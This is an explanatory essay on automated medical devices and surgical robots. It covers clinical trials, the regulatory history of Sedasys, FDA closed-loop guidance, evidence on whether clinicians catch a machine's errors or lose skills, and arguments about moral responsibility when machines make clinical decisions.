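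Nurses or respiratory therapists usually adjust the oxygen that patients receive through a nasal tube or mask. In SAVE-O2 AI, a trial published in August 2026 and analysed by Critical Care Reviews, a machine adjusted it for 152 patients and staff adjusted it for 148 others at four American hospitals. Staff typically checked patients every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. Patients spent 85% of the time in the acceptable oxygen range with the machine, compared with 63% with staff.

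Most of that gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. Time at dangerously low levels fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%, and the trial showed no clear effect on respiratory failure, time in hospital or deaths. Every patient wore two oxygen sensors. The gain was 28 percentage points on the machine's own sensor but 14 on the hospital's, so using the machine's sensor alone would have doubled the apparent benefit.

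While one patient in SAVE-O2 AI was asleep, a poor sensor signal led the device to raise the oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute. The patient then had a nosebleed. The device had worked as designed but was responding to a false reading, and its upper limit helped to keep the consequences mild. The researchers afterwards required humidified oxygen at flows above 8 litres a minute.

In both trials, the machines controlled their target measures at least as well as staff did, but patients did not clearly recover sooner. One remaining argument for automation is that it frees staff for other work, but SAVE-O2 AI did not measure workload, and The Bottom Line leaves the effect of automated ventilators on workload to future research.

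### Anaesthesia and the implanted defibrillator

During an operation, an anaesthetist continually adjusts drug doses to keep the patient asleep without giving too much. A closed-loop system can make these adjustments automatically for propofol, a fast-acting anaesthetic, using the bispectral index, which estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain activity.

A 2024 trial, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, enrolled 120 children aged one to six. The target index was 50 in both groups. The closed-loop group spent more time between 40 and 60, the range the researchers considered adequate, and less time too lightly anaesthetised. The system changed the propofol rate more often than the anaesthetists did. It ran only during the maintenance phase, so the trial did not test automating the start of anaesthesia or the child's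 waking.

An implanted defibrillator intervenes more drastically than any of these devices. When it detects a life-threatening heart rhythm, it shocks the heart within seconds. A doctor programs which rhythms it should treat, but nobody approves the individual shock. The patient may already be unconscious, and by the time a doctor arrived and read the trace, it could be too late. The case for delegating this decision therefore doesn't depend on showing that the device has better judgement than a cardiologist.

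A defibrillator can misread a harmless heart rhythm and give a painful, unnecessary shock. Patients and doctors accept that risk because failing to give a needed shock can be fatal. They would have less reason to accept a similar risk of error when the decision could wait five minutes for a doctor.

### The rise and withdrawal of Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine from Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson (J&J), that gave propofol during colonoscopy and upper-gut endoscopy. The technology worked fairly well, but the machine failed commercially.

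Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its American label warns that only people trained in general anaesthesia who are not also carrying out the procedure should give it. Gastroenterologists petitioned the FDA in 2005 to remove that warning, but anaesthesiologists opposed them and the agency rejected the petition in August 2010 (American Society of Anesthesiologists, *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol*, 2010). Sedasys offered gastroenterologists another way to use the drug without an anaesthetist in the room.

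The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how Sedasys gave propofol. The doctor's team entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and gave it over three minutes. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It prompted the patient, by sound or vibration, to squeeze a handset, and limited dose increases if the patient responded poorly. If oxygen began to fall, the machine paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

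Sedasys had more freedom to reduce sedation than to deepen it, because a clinician had to request any increase above the planned dose. When blood pressure was low, the machine sounded an alarm and left the response to clinicians rather than changing the dose, since the drug might not be the cause. Clinicians could give an extra dose even during a low-oxygen alarm, although the machine warned them first.

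In the main trial, 496 patients were sedated with Sedasys and 504 received the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid from a nurse directed by the gastroenterologist. During colonoscopy, 5% of Sedasys patients had a significant drop in oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. Sedasys patients also recovered faster, in an average of 2.7 minutes compared with 6.3. But 12 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five (1.0%) in the other group.

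On 28 May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approving Sedasys, J&J's anesthesia system, with conditions, but the agency refused. In Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Rejects J&J Anesthesia System*, a company spokeswoman says the "not approvable" letter came in the first quarter of 2010. FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) dates it to October 2009, but it also gives the wrong month for the panel meeting, so the company's date is probably right. European and Canadian regulators approved the system in May 2010.

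The FDA recorded three safety concerns after the panel meeting: the cases of deep sedation did not support letting more kinds of staff give propofol, no study had tested the company's proposed training, and extra training in airway management would not make up for the lack of anaesthesia training. The machine could stop the drug, but it could not open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient, so someone nearby had to be able to do both.

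The FDA and J&J also disagreed about the trial's comparison group. The Becker's ASC article *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* reports that the FDA asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, and that J&J complained the agency had not raised this before refusing approval. The FDA's request was reasonable in substance, since the trial compared Sedasys with older drugs and not with an anaesthetist giving propofol. But the original comparison was also relevant, because many patients would otherwise have had the older drugs.

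J&J appealed, then withdrew the appeal when the agency agreed to review the application again, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*. The FDA sent an "approvable" letter on 29 February 2012 and gave approval on 3 May 2013, with these restrictions:

- Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild disease, and the machine could provide only minimal to moderate sedation.
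- The person managing the sedation needed specific training and could have no other job during the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

The company also had to run two studies before the FDA would consider lifting the last restriction. One would follow staff responses to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the restriction in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to show that anaesthesia staff had to rescue no more than 1 in 1,000.

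Anaesthetists were still unhappy. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* describes "tremendous pushback" from them over patient safety. They also stood to lose work to the machine, but the cases of deep sedation in the trial gave some grounds for their concern. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of their society, told AORN (2024), the association of operating-room nurses, that the FDA's wording on availability was "a bit fuzzy". The agency's summary requires the professional to be on site but doesn't specify how many minutes away they may be, or whether they may be anaesthetising another patient at the time.

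J&J stopped selling Sedasys in March 2016. Becker's ASC, citing MarketWatch, links the decision to a restructuring of J&J's device business and reports that a company insider described weak sales. Neither explanation involves an injured patient. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* adds that only a handful of facilities had received the machine. The requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site probably hurt sales, because a clinic that still had to pay for one would save much less by buying the machine.

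### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA's guidance of 29 September 2023 covers closed-loop technology in general. It is not binding and gives few specific recommendations for control rules that use machine learning. It matters for robots because it deals in detail with the moment when a machine stops making the decisions.

The FDA's example of a lost signal is a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump can continue at a preset rate while it alerts the user. The screen should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has had, how the vital signs have changed and how to fix the fault. If the user then gives treatment manually, the device should prompt the user to enter the details before it resumes, or its count of the drug in the patient's body will be wrong.

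A handover must also leave the user enough time to take over. Manufacturers should consider how quickly the user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. If safety depends on a person stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that people can do so reliably, not just instructions telling the nurse to intervene.

Training should cover the device's limits and how to recognise when it is near them, for example when it is giving the maximum dose and the patient is not responding. The FDA suggests that trainees may need simulations in which they experience automation failures and their own over-reliance, so that they learn to question the device before using it on patients.

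In the guidance, the FDA also warns that a closed loop can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. If a patient is bleeding slowly and a pump keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure, the pressure looks normal and no alarm sounds. A nurse who had to keep raising the dose by hand would wonder why. The FDA therefore wants the device to show its current and past doses, with alarms if necessary.

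### Conditions that made these devices acceptable

The devices that hospitals have accepted work toward a measurable target, such as a glucose level, which a person still chooses. Their range of action is narrow, and they usually increase or decrease one treatment within fixed limits. Staff can generally correct an error before it does lasting harm, and if the device stops, the patient is safe long enough for someone to take over.

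The errors are not fully reversible. Clinicians cannot remove insulin from a patient, but they can counter it with sugar. Propofol wears off within minutes, but someone has to keep the patient breathing until it does. Sedasys met most of these conditions, and the FDA was mainly concerned about the safe fallback, which depended on skills that the machine's users might not have.

The defibrillator is an exception. Nobody can undo a shock or take over in time, but without it the patient may die. The argument for stroke robots in places without a specialist is similar.

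### Why surgery is harder

Cutting the cystic duct during gallbladder removal fails most of these tests. Nobody can undo a mistaken cut, and the robot cannot determine from a sensor reading alone that cutting is safe. The critical view has a score, but the Bhopal series showed that a good score does not always mean the surgeon should go ahead.

Limits are also less dependable in surgery. A maximum of 3 units an hour still limits how much an insulin pump delivers when its glucose sensor is wrong. A surgical robot could have a forbidden zone around the common bile duct, but if the software mistakes one duct for another, the zone will be in the wrong place and won't protect against that mistake.

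Robots already take irreversible steps, such as milling bone, but they follow a plan that the surgeon has approved, so few decisions are left to the robot.

Defenders of surgical automation can reply that some of the smaller steps in an operation fit the closed-loop conditions well. Suturing is a good candidate. A surgeon can mark where the stitches should go and a camera can measure their spacing, which leaves the robot a narrow job. The surgeon can often replace a badly placed stitch, and the robot can usually pause between stitches without endangering the patient. In live pigs, STAR got about a third of its stitches wrong at the first attempt. That error rate would be unacceptable for cuts, but it is less serious when someone can redo the stitch.

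The reply is convincing for simple stitching under a surgeon's eye. It is weaker for joining bowel, because every pass of the needle makes a hole and a stitch that is too tight can cut off the tissue's blood supply. Evenly spaced stitches also do not guarantee that the join will heal. The ventilator and oxygen trials showed that a machine can control its target well without clearly improving the patient's recovery. Surgeons could test a robot's bowel join for leaks before closing the abdomen, as they can with their own, but a join that passes may still leak several days later.

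## Human oversight and whether it catches errors

Human oversight means a person can prevent, stop or correct what a machine does. If a robot sewed a bowel join, for example, the hospital would expect a surgeon to notice a bad stitch and have it redone. Nearly every plan for automating surgery or nursing relies on such oversight, and Krieger's promise that a surgeon would always supervise SRT-H is typical. But supervision protects patients only if the supervisor notices mistakes in time, and the limited evidence so far suggests that experts miss many of them.

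### Four forms of oversight

When a surgeon approves each action, the robot proposes a step and waits. The surgeon has to see both the proposal and the anatomy, know enough to judge the step without the robot's help, and accept or refuse it. The surgeon usually has enough time, because a robot can hold an open clip around a duct for a minute. The number of approvals is a bigger problem. A surgeon could reasonably approve each of SRT-H's 17 tasks, but its high-level policy issues a new instruction every three seconds, and nobody could properly consider 20 approvals a minute.

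One form of oversight lets the robot carry on unless the surgeon stops it. The surgeon has to watch the instruments continuously, know what the robot is about to do and intervene before it does harm, often within a second or two. If the robot is about to cut the wrong duct, for example, the surgeon probably has to stop it before the scissors start to close.

Before the robot starts, someone sets limits on where it may go, how hard it may pull or how much of a drug it may give. Setting them requires scans or the patient's history, and enough experience to foresee what could go wrong, but there may be hours or days to do it. Nobody has to react quickly to enforce the limits, but someone still has to notice if the patient's condition no longer matches the plan.

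After a procedure, a surgeon or committee reviews the video, the robot's records and the patient's recovery, usually over days or weeks. The reviewers need the authority to change how the hospital uses the robot or to withdraw it. Their review mostly protects later patients. Software can help, and *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, describes this as one of the software's most credible near-term uses. The software can find the moment when the surgeon divided the cystic duct and select a clip of the critical view. A person then confirms the clip, and a wrong selection doesn't injure the patient because the operation is already over.

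A hospital could use all four kinds of oversight in one gallbladder removal by limiting the robot's force on the liver, having the surgeon watch while the robot holds tissue, requiring approval before each clip and cut, and reviewing the video the following week.

The common phrase "human in the loop" can refer to different forms of oversight. Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, use it both for today's da Vinci, which the surgeon steers throughout, and for future robots that would act by themselves under supervision. The surgeon would have a different job in each case.

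### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act will require manufacturers to design "high-risk" AI systems, a category that can include AI in medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement does not apply yet. The oversight measures will have to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Manufacturers can build the measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

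The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

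These requirements are sensible, but some are hard to meet in surgery. Nobody can reverse a cut, and a robot that halts with an artery half clipped is not in a safe state unless someone can complete the step. Overseers who are aware of automation bias can still succumb to it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The FDA's closed-loop guidance goes further by calling for tests of whether people can step in reliably.

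### What 19 surgeons did with wrong suggestions

In an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026) tested whether surgeons catch a machine's mistakes. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary, reports that 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The surgeons accepted or rejected overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a real AI.

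The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones, a difference of only about 16 percentage points. If the 71 answers were independent, the true acceptance rate for wrong suggestions could plausibly be from 49% to 72%. The range is probably wider, because each surgeon gave several answers.

To see what these rates could mean in practice, suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions and 20 of them are wrong.

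| | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon accepts | 754 | 12 | 766 |
| Surgeon refuses | 226 | 8 | 234 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, the surgeons would reject 8 of the wrong ones and accept the other 12. They would also reject 226 correct suggestions. The share of wrong suggestions would fall only from 2% before review to 1.6% among those accepted (12 of 766), so the surgeons' approval adds very little reassurance.

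Refusing a correct suggestion does no harm if the surgeon then cuts somewhere equally good. But the surgeon must choose where to cut in all 234 refused cases, and some of those choices may be wrong. Review prevents 8 errors. If all errors are equally serious, it improves results only if the surgeon makes fewer than 8 errors in those 234 cases, or about 3.4%, and makes results worse if the surgeon makes more.

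The experiment cannot show how often any of this would happen in an operating theatre. A surgeon looking at a still frame cannot move the camera, pull the tissue aside or ask a colleague. With a real patient, the surgeon might look more carefully, or might be tired and in a hurry. Surgeons can also reasonably disagree about where to cut, which may explain some of the refused suggestions. Accepting a wrong suggestion does not prove automation bias, because the surgeon might have chosen the same place without help.

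The share of wrong suggestions was also unusually high. The published percentages imply about 160 right suggestions alongside the 71 wrong ones, so nearly a third were wrong. Surgeons using software that was right 98% of the time would probably come to trust it and refuse fewer than 226 right suggestions, but they might also accept more than 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

### Why experts accept a machine's mistakes

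PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes some of the reasons people rely too much on technology, and these are likely to apply in hospitals. People tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, especially when busy or under time pressure, and they often assume that a machine analyses information better than they do.

The way software presents its advice can make errors harder to catch. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 review, warns that a probability shown to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. It also notes that people may fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a surgeon who sees no warning near the bile duct may assume the area is safe when the software has failed to recognise the duct.

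*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a SAGES white paper, argues that AI changes the human part of surgical risk rather than removing it. Surgeons rely on mental shortcuts to decide quickly under pressure, and the software's output can also mislead them.

An AI display that helps junior surgeons recognise injuries might hinder senior ones. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch operation videos with or without AI overlays and report any injury they saw. In one video, surgeons with a specialist certificate recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it. The difference could be due to chance, and surgeons without the certificate did better with the overlay. The study suggests that overlays may occasionally distract experienced surgeons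 from their usual way of searching the image, but calls this speculative. The overall result favoured the overlay by 6.7 percentage points, also with wide uncertainty.

### Taking over in the middle of a task

After noticing an error, the surgeon has to work out what has happened, stop the robot, take the controls and repair the damage. Suppose the surgeon takes one second to notice the error, two to understand it and one to reach the controls. During those four seconds, SRT-H would receive at least one new instruction, so the instruments might no longer be where the surgeon last saw them.

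A surgeon who takes over after only watching a robot operate may know much less about which tissue tore easily and how many clips are in place than one who did the whole operation by hand. A surgeon who was answering messages may first have to work out which tube is which. A useful handover display would show the last few actions, the current position of each instrument and the reason the robot stopped. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA recommends something similar for when a drug pump returns to manual control.

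Aviation has long had the same problem. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 article on surgical innovation, describes how autopilots made flying much safer but also made some pilots less aware of what the aircraft was doing and less skilled at flying by hand. It argues that surgeons could also lose awareness and skill as AI becomes more reliable. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a surgeon dealing with a bleeding artery does not have the minutes to respond that a pilot may have at cruising height.

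Calling for help is less effective if the robot does it too often, because people respond more slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after hearing many that did not matter. This tendency is called alarm fatigue, and nurses are particularly exposed to it because they may be responsible for several patients and machines at once.

Even a good alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off if the problem it detects is rare. Suppose a device checks ward patients every hour, and in one check out of 1,000 a patient is seriously deteriorating. The alarm catches 95% of these cases and goes off wrongly in 2% of the other checks. In 1,000 checks it would raise about 20 false alarms and one true one. A nurse who has answered 20 false alarms has good reason to expect another, although the next patient may be the one who needs help. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would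 also miss more deteriorating patients.

One way to check for alarm fatigue is to record how staff respond to real alarms, as in the study the FDA required for Sedasys. This tests oversight much better than checking whether the alarm is loud enough.

### Whether people lose the skill they need to supervise

A supervisor also needs to be able to do the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

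Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors may have got used to the software and searched less carefully without it.

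The study could not show that AI caused the drop because the researchers did not randomise anyone. According to the review, the season, the mix of patients or some other change over time could explain the result. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the team's original conclusion that AI exposure "might reduce" detection. The team later told critics that the work was hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

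The critics disagreed about what the result meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) separate automation bias, a failure of judgement at the bedside, from "skill reallocation", which happens slowly as people practise a task less and turn their attention elsewhere. They think reallocation is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, are more worried, and cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, as if the doctors were looking for the software's marks instead of polyps.

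A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

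| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was clearly better or worse after adjustment for differences between patients. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

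The Norwegian result is stronger than the Polish one because the researchers planned the study in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, but it is not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed. Loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven.

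Colonoscopy is also a mild test of how much practice doctors lose to automation, because the software helped with only one part of the work. The doctors still steered the camera, examined the bowel and removed the polyps. A surgeon whose robot performed the whole operation would lose practice at nearly every part of it.

### How a surgeon who no longer operates could stay ready

Suppose a surgeon does 100 gallbladder removals a year, then hands them to a robot that needs the surgeon to take over twice a year. The surgeon's hands-on practice falls from 100 operations a year to two, and those two are likely to be among the hardest, with bleeding or unclear anatomy. As the robot improves, the surgeon gets even less practice and is less prepared for the next emergency.

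The simplest remedy is for the surgeon to keep doing some operations by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" practice, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how people perform with and without AI. A surgeon who kept one operation in four would do 25 a year by hand. But if the robot were safer than the surgeon, those 25 patients would be taking an extra risk so that the surgeon could rescue others later, and they would have to know this and agree to it. Simulation avoids this problem, but it is only useful if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

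Separate audits are much easier in colonoscopy than in surgery. Doctors find an adenoma in about a quarter of colonoscopies, so a fall in skill can show up within months. Bile duct injuries are far too rare to reveal a decline, since a surgeon doing 25 gallbladder removals a year by hand would expect to cause one about every 13 years. The hospital would need to track something it can measure in every operation, such as whether the surgeon obtains a good critical view.

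Another option is to have one surgeon supervise the robots while another, who still operates every week, stays close enough to take over. This keeps the second surgeon's skills current, but it costs more and would not work in a hospital with only one surgeon.

Trainees have a harder problem because they may never acquire the skill. The cardiac surgery review warns that a trainee who follows step-by-step prompts can complete an operation without building a lasting understanding of the anatomy or of what to do when things go wrong. It suggests testing whether the trainee performs as well without the prompts. Today's supervisors learned surgery by operating, and nobody knows whether someone who learned mainly by supervising could rescue a patient.

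### Who should have the final say

Dasgupta says in *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed* that "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers". Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues, a group based mostly at King's College London, propose software that offers the surgeon several options for the next step, each with its probability of a good outcome and a range of uncertainty. The surgeon chooses one, changes it if necessary and carries it out, then tells the rest of the team what to do.

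There are three arguments against letting software make surgical decisions. Responsibility for errors would be unclear if the software decided while people were still involved. Software trained on past cases will struggle with emergencies and unusual patients. The surgeon also generally understands best what is happening in the operation. The last two arguments are reasonable for current systems, but they would weaken if the software became better at handling rare cases.

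Granados and colleagues' own article contains evidence against relying on this arrangement. It cites research showing that, on average, people working with AI perform better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The results were worst for decision-making tasks. Granados and colleagues also acknowledge that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker have sometimes ignored colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. A display that showed its advice only to the surgeon could make that more likely, since a nurse who had not seen a warning could not ask about it.

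This research supports the view that a weak reviewer may add risk. If the software is better than the surgeon, each override has a fair chance of replacing a good decision with a worse one. The 3.4% threshold in the illustration shows how easily that could happen. But most of the research is not about surgery, and the severity of errors matters as well as their average number. A surgeon who stops only 8 of 20 wrong suggestions is still worth having if those 8 would have killed someone and the other 12 would have made little difference. The argument against weak reviewers is therefore stronger for routine, low-risk choices than for rare, disastrous ones.

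In a commentary on the King's article, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University puts more emphasis on the robot's design. He argues that surgeon and robot need a shared understanding of the situation, clear communication of the surgeon's intentions, and a model of the individual patient that keeps the robot within protective boundaries. Such boundaries work even when nobody is paying attention, but a forbidden zone around the bile duct, for example, protects the patient only if the model has identified the anatomy correctly.

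Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health, an American hospital group, accept that AI could standardise surgery and improve results, but they want surgeons to still be able to innovate and develop the judgement needed to oversee autonomous systems. This is the most important objection in the long run, because the King's proposal depends on a supply of expert surgeons that automation could gradually reduce.

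Intuitive (2026), which makes the da Vinci, describes five layers of AI: good data, useful insights, guidance during operations, help with precision and control, and "supervised autonomy", its long-term aim. Supervised autonomy would extend what a surgeon can do while the surgeon keeps control and remains accountable. This general direction is similar to the King's position, but Intuitive does not say how closely the surgeon would supervise, which matters more to a patient than the name. Keeping the surgeon accountable may also suit the manufacturer if something goes wrong.

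### What better design can repair

**Stated uncertainty.** A robot that stops and asks when its uncertainty is high lets the surgeon concentrate on the cases that need attention. Suppose the software in the earlier example flags 100 of its 1,000 suggestions as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The surgeon decides those 100 independently and gets 2% of them wrong. That leaves about 7 errors, 5 that the software did not flag and 2 made by the surgeon. If the surgeon instead reviewed all 1,000 at the rates in the Morais experiment, with the same 2% error rate after refusing a suggestion, there would be about 17. The benefit depends on the software flagging the suggestions that are wrong, because any error it does not flag would reach the patient unchecked.

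Before an irreversible step such as cutting, the robot could pause until the surgeon confirmed the critical view. A pause alone may achieve little, because people can learn to press "confirm" without looking. It would probably work better if the surgeon had to mark the cystic duct before seeing the software's answer, and the robot went ahead only if the two agreed. The surgeon would then have to make an independent judgement. Budzyń and colleagues mention techniques of this kind, which make people think before accepting advice, but say only that they might help. A hospital should save such pauses for clipping and cutting, since a surgeon who faced one every minute would soon stop taking them seriously.

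A hard limit on force can stop a robot from tearing the liver even if the surgeon is looking elsewhere. Such limits are most dependable when they rely on something the robot can measure directly, like force or distance travelled, rather than on recognising the anatomy.

Granados and colleagues recommend simulation training for whole surgical teams. The drills should include robots that fail without warning, so that the surgeon has to notice the problem, take over and control the bleeding while the nurse changes the instruments. They should also include cases where the robot is right, because a team that expects a failure every time will learn to intervene too often.

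Drills can also measure how well surgeons catch a robot's errors. A hospital could insert 50 wrong suggestions among several hundred right ones in simulated operations and count how many its surgeons catch. That would be enough to distinguish surgeons who catch 40% of errors from those who catch 80%, without putting a patient at risk. A manufacturer that relies on surgeons to catch its robot's mistakes could reasonably be required to publish their catch rate before the robot operates on anyone.

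## Responsibility, liability and patient consent

A manufacturer that relies on surgeons to catch its robot's mistakes also leaves them responsible for any they miss. Some ethicists think clinical decisions should stay with people because only people can be held responsible for them. Others fear that once robots make these decisions, nobody will be to blame when a patient is hurt. Courts have to settle the narrower question of who must pay compensation.

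### Whether only a moral agent may decide

A moral agent is someone who can tell right from wrong and answer for what they do. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, argue that nurses are moral agents, that AI systems are not, and that nurses should not give up this role to them. They do not set out the argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Whoever makes a clinical decision must be able to answer for it.
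2. Only a moral agent can answer for a decision.
3. Robots are not moral agents.
4. Robots should therefore not make clinical decisions.

Few people dispute the third step for today's machines. Ulrich and colleagues cite philosophers who tie moral agency to sentience, the capacity to feel, and who find no sentience in current AI. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) adds that if an AI misdiagnosed a patient who then died, blaming the AI would seem misguided. Floridi and Sanders use the term "moral agent" more broadly, applying it to some machines and to a rescue dog, which does good without understanding why. Ulrich and colleagues worry that this does away with accountability. The term makes little difference to delegation, because the person who delegates a task still has to explain that decision, just as a handler has to explain why he sent a rescue dog into a building.

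The first step is more doubtful, because people usually answer for a decision some time after making it. A nurse who gives a drug overnight may explain the decision to a doctor in the morning or to a licensing board a year later. A cardiologist can explain how she programmed an implanted defibrillator long after it has given a shock. Requiring someone to answer at the moment of decision would rule out the use of implanted defibrillators.

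Ulrich and colleagues make a good reply: nurses must recognise when a protocol no longer fits the patient, and no later explanation can make up for failing to do so. This objection concerns judgement rather than answering for decisions. It would be much weaker if a machine recognised such cases as reliably as nurses do, which researchers can test.

A person who authorises a robot can answer for only part of what it does. A surgeon can explain why she chose the robot for this patient, what evidence she relied on and how closely she watched, but not why it mistook one tube for another. A resident who made that mistake could answer for it, but a robot cannot. Authorisers further from the patient can explain even less. A committee that bought the robot two years ago can cite only its average results, so someone who knows the patient should approve each use.

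In *Possibilities and ethical issues of entrusting nursing tasks to robots and artificial intelligence* (2023), Ibuki, Nakazawa and Ibuki, ethicists in Japan, examined whether machines could meet four ethical standards of nursing: advocacy, accountability, cooperation and caring. According to Medical Xpress' *AI nursing ethics*, they thought AI could tell patients about errors and treatment options, but questioned whether it could understand a patient's values or mediate between patient and hospital. For accountability, they suggested AI that can explain its decisions. Such explanations would help engineers find a fault, but a robot still could not lose its licence or apologise sincerely. Tokyo University of Science (2023) quotes Tomohide Ibuki as saying that the analysis does not rule out building nursing's ethical concepts into robots in future.

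Better outcomes could also outweigh the loss of a person who can be held responsible. Suppose a robot injured the bile duct in 1 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and surgeons in about 3. No robot has such a record, but over 750,000 operations a year it would mean 750 injuries instead of 2,250. Requiring a human decision would then lead to 1,500 more injuries a year, and I doubt many of those patients would accept their injury in exchange for having someone to blame.

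The moral agency argument is much stronger when the right decision depends on what the patient values. Ulrich and colleagues want clear limits on AI in discussions about the end of life. Whether to keep treating a dying man depends on what he wants from his last weeks, and injury rates cannot show that a machine chose well for him. Ulrich and colleagues also value a nurse's presence for its own sake, so better results elsewhere would not make up for losing it. The argument therefore gives good reason to have people decide whether to operate, but much less reason to stop a robot from placing a clip.

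### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can fairly blame people only for what they could control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. An ordinary product's instructions divide control between the user and the manufacturer. We blame the owner if a candle in normal use burns down a house, but the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

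A machine that learns upsets this division of responsibility, because its behaviour depends partly on experience that neither the programmer nor the user chose. When it causes harm, nobody could have predicted the act, so it would be unfair to blame the people involved. The machine cannot be blamed either, so nobody can be held responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made false alarms more common. A healthy patient who gets a false diagnosis may suffer badly, even though the programmer did the best anyone could. The system is meant for places that have no expert to check each result. A stroke robot in a hospital without a stroke specialist would raise the same difficulty.

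Someone may be to blame for a robot's act even if nobody could have predicted that particular act. A manufacturer can predict that its robot will mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct in some patients, even though it cannot predict which ones. It can measure how often this happens, find out which anatomy makes the mistake more likely and decide whether to sell the robot. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes a similar point by comparison with an allergic reaction to a drug that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The patient is unlucky, but nobody thinks the reaction raises a new kind of moral problem.

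Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics about how well machines usually perform are no guarantee against error. That is true, but surgeons offer no guarantee either. We judge surgeons by whether they took reasonable care given the risks they knew about, and we can judge manufacturers the same way.

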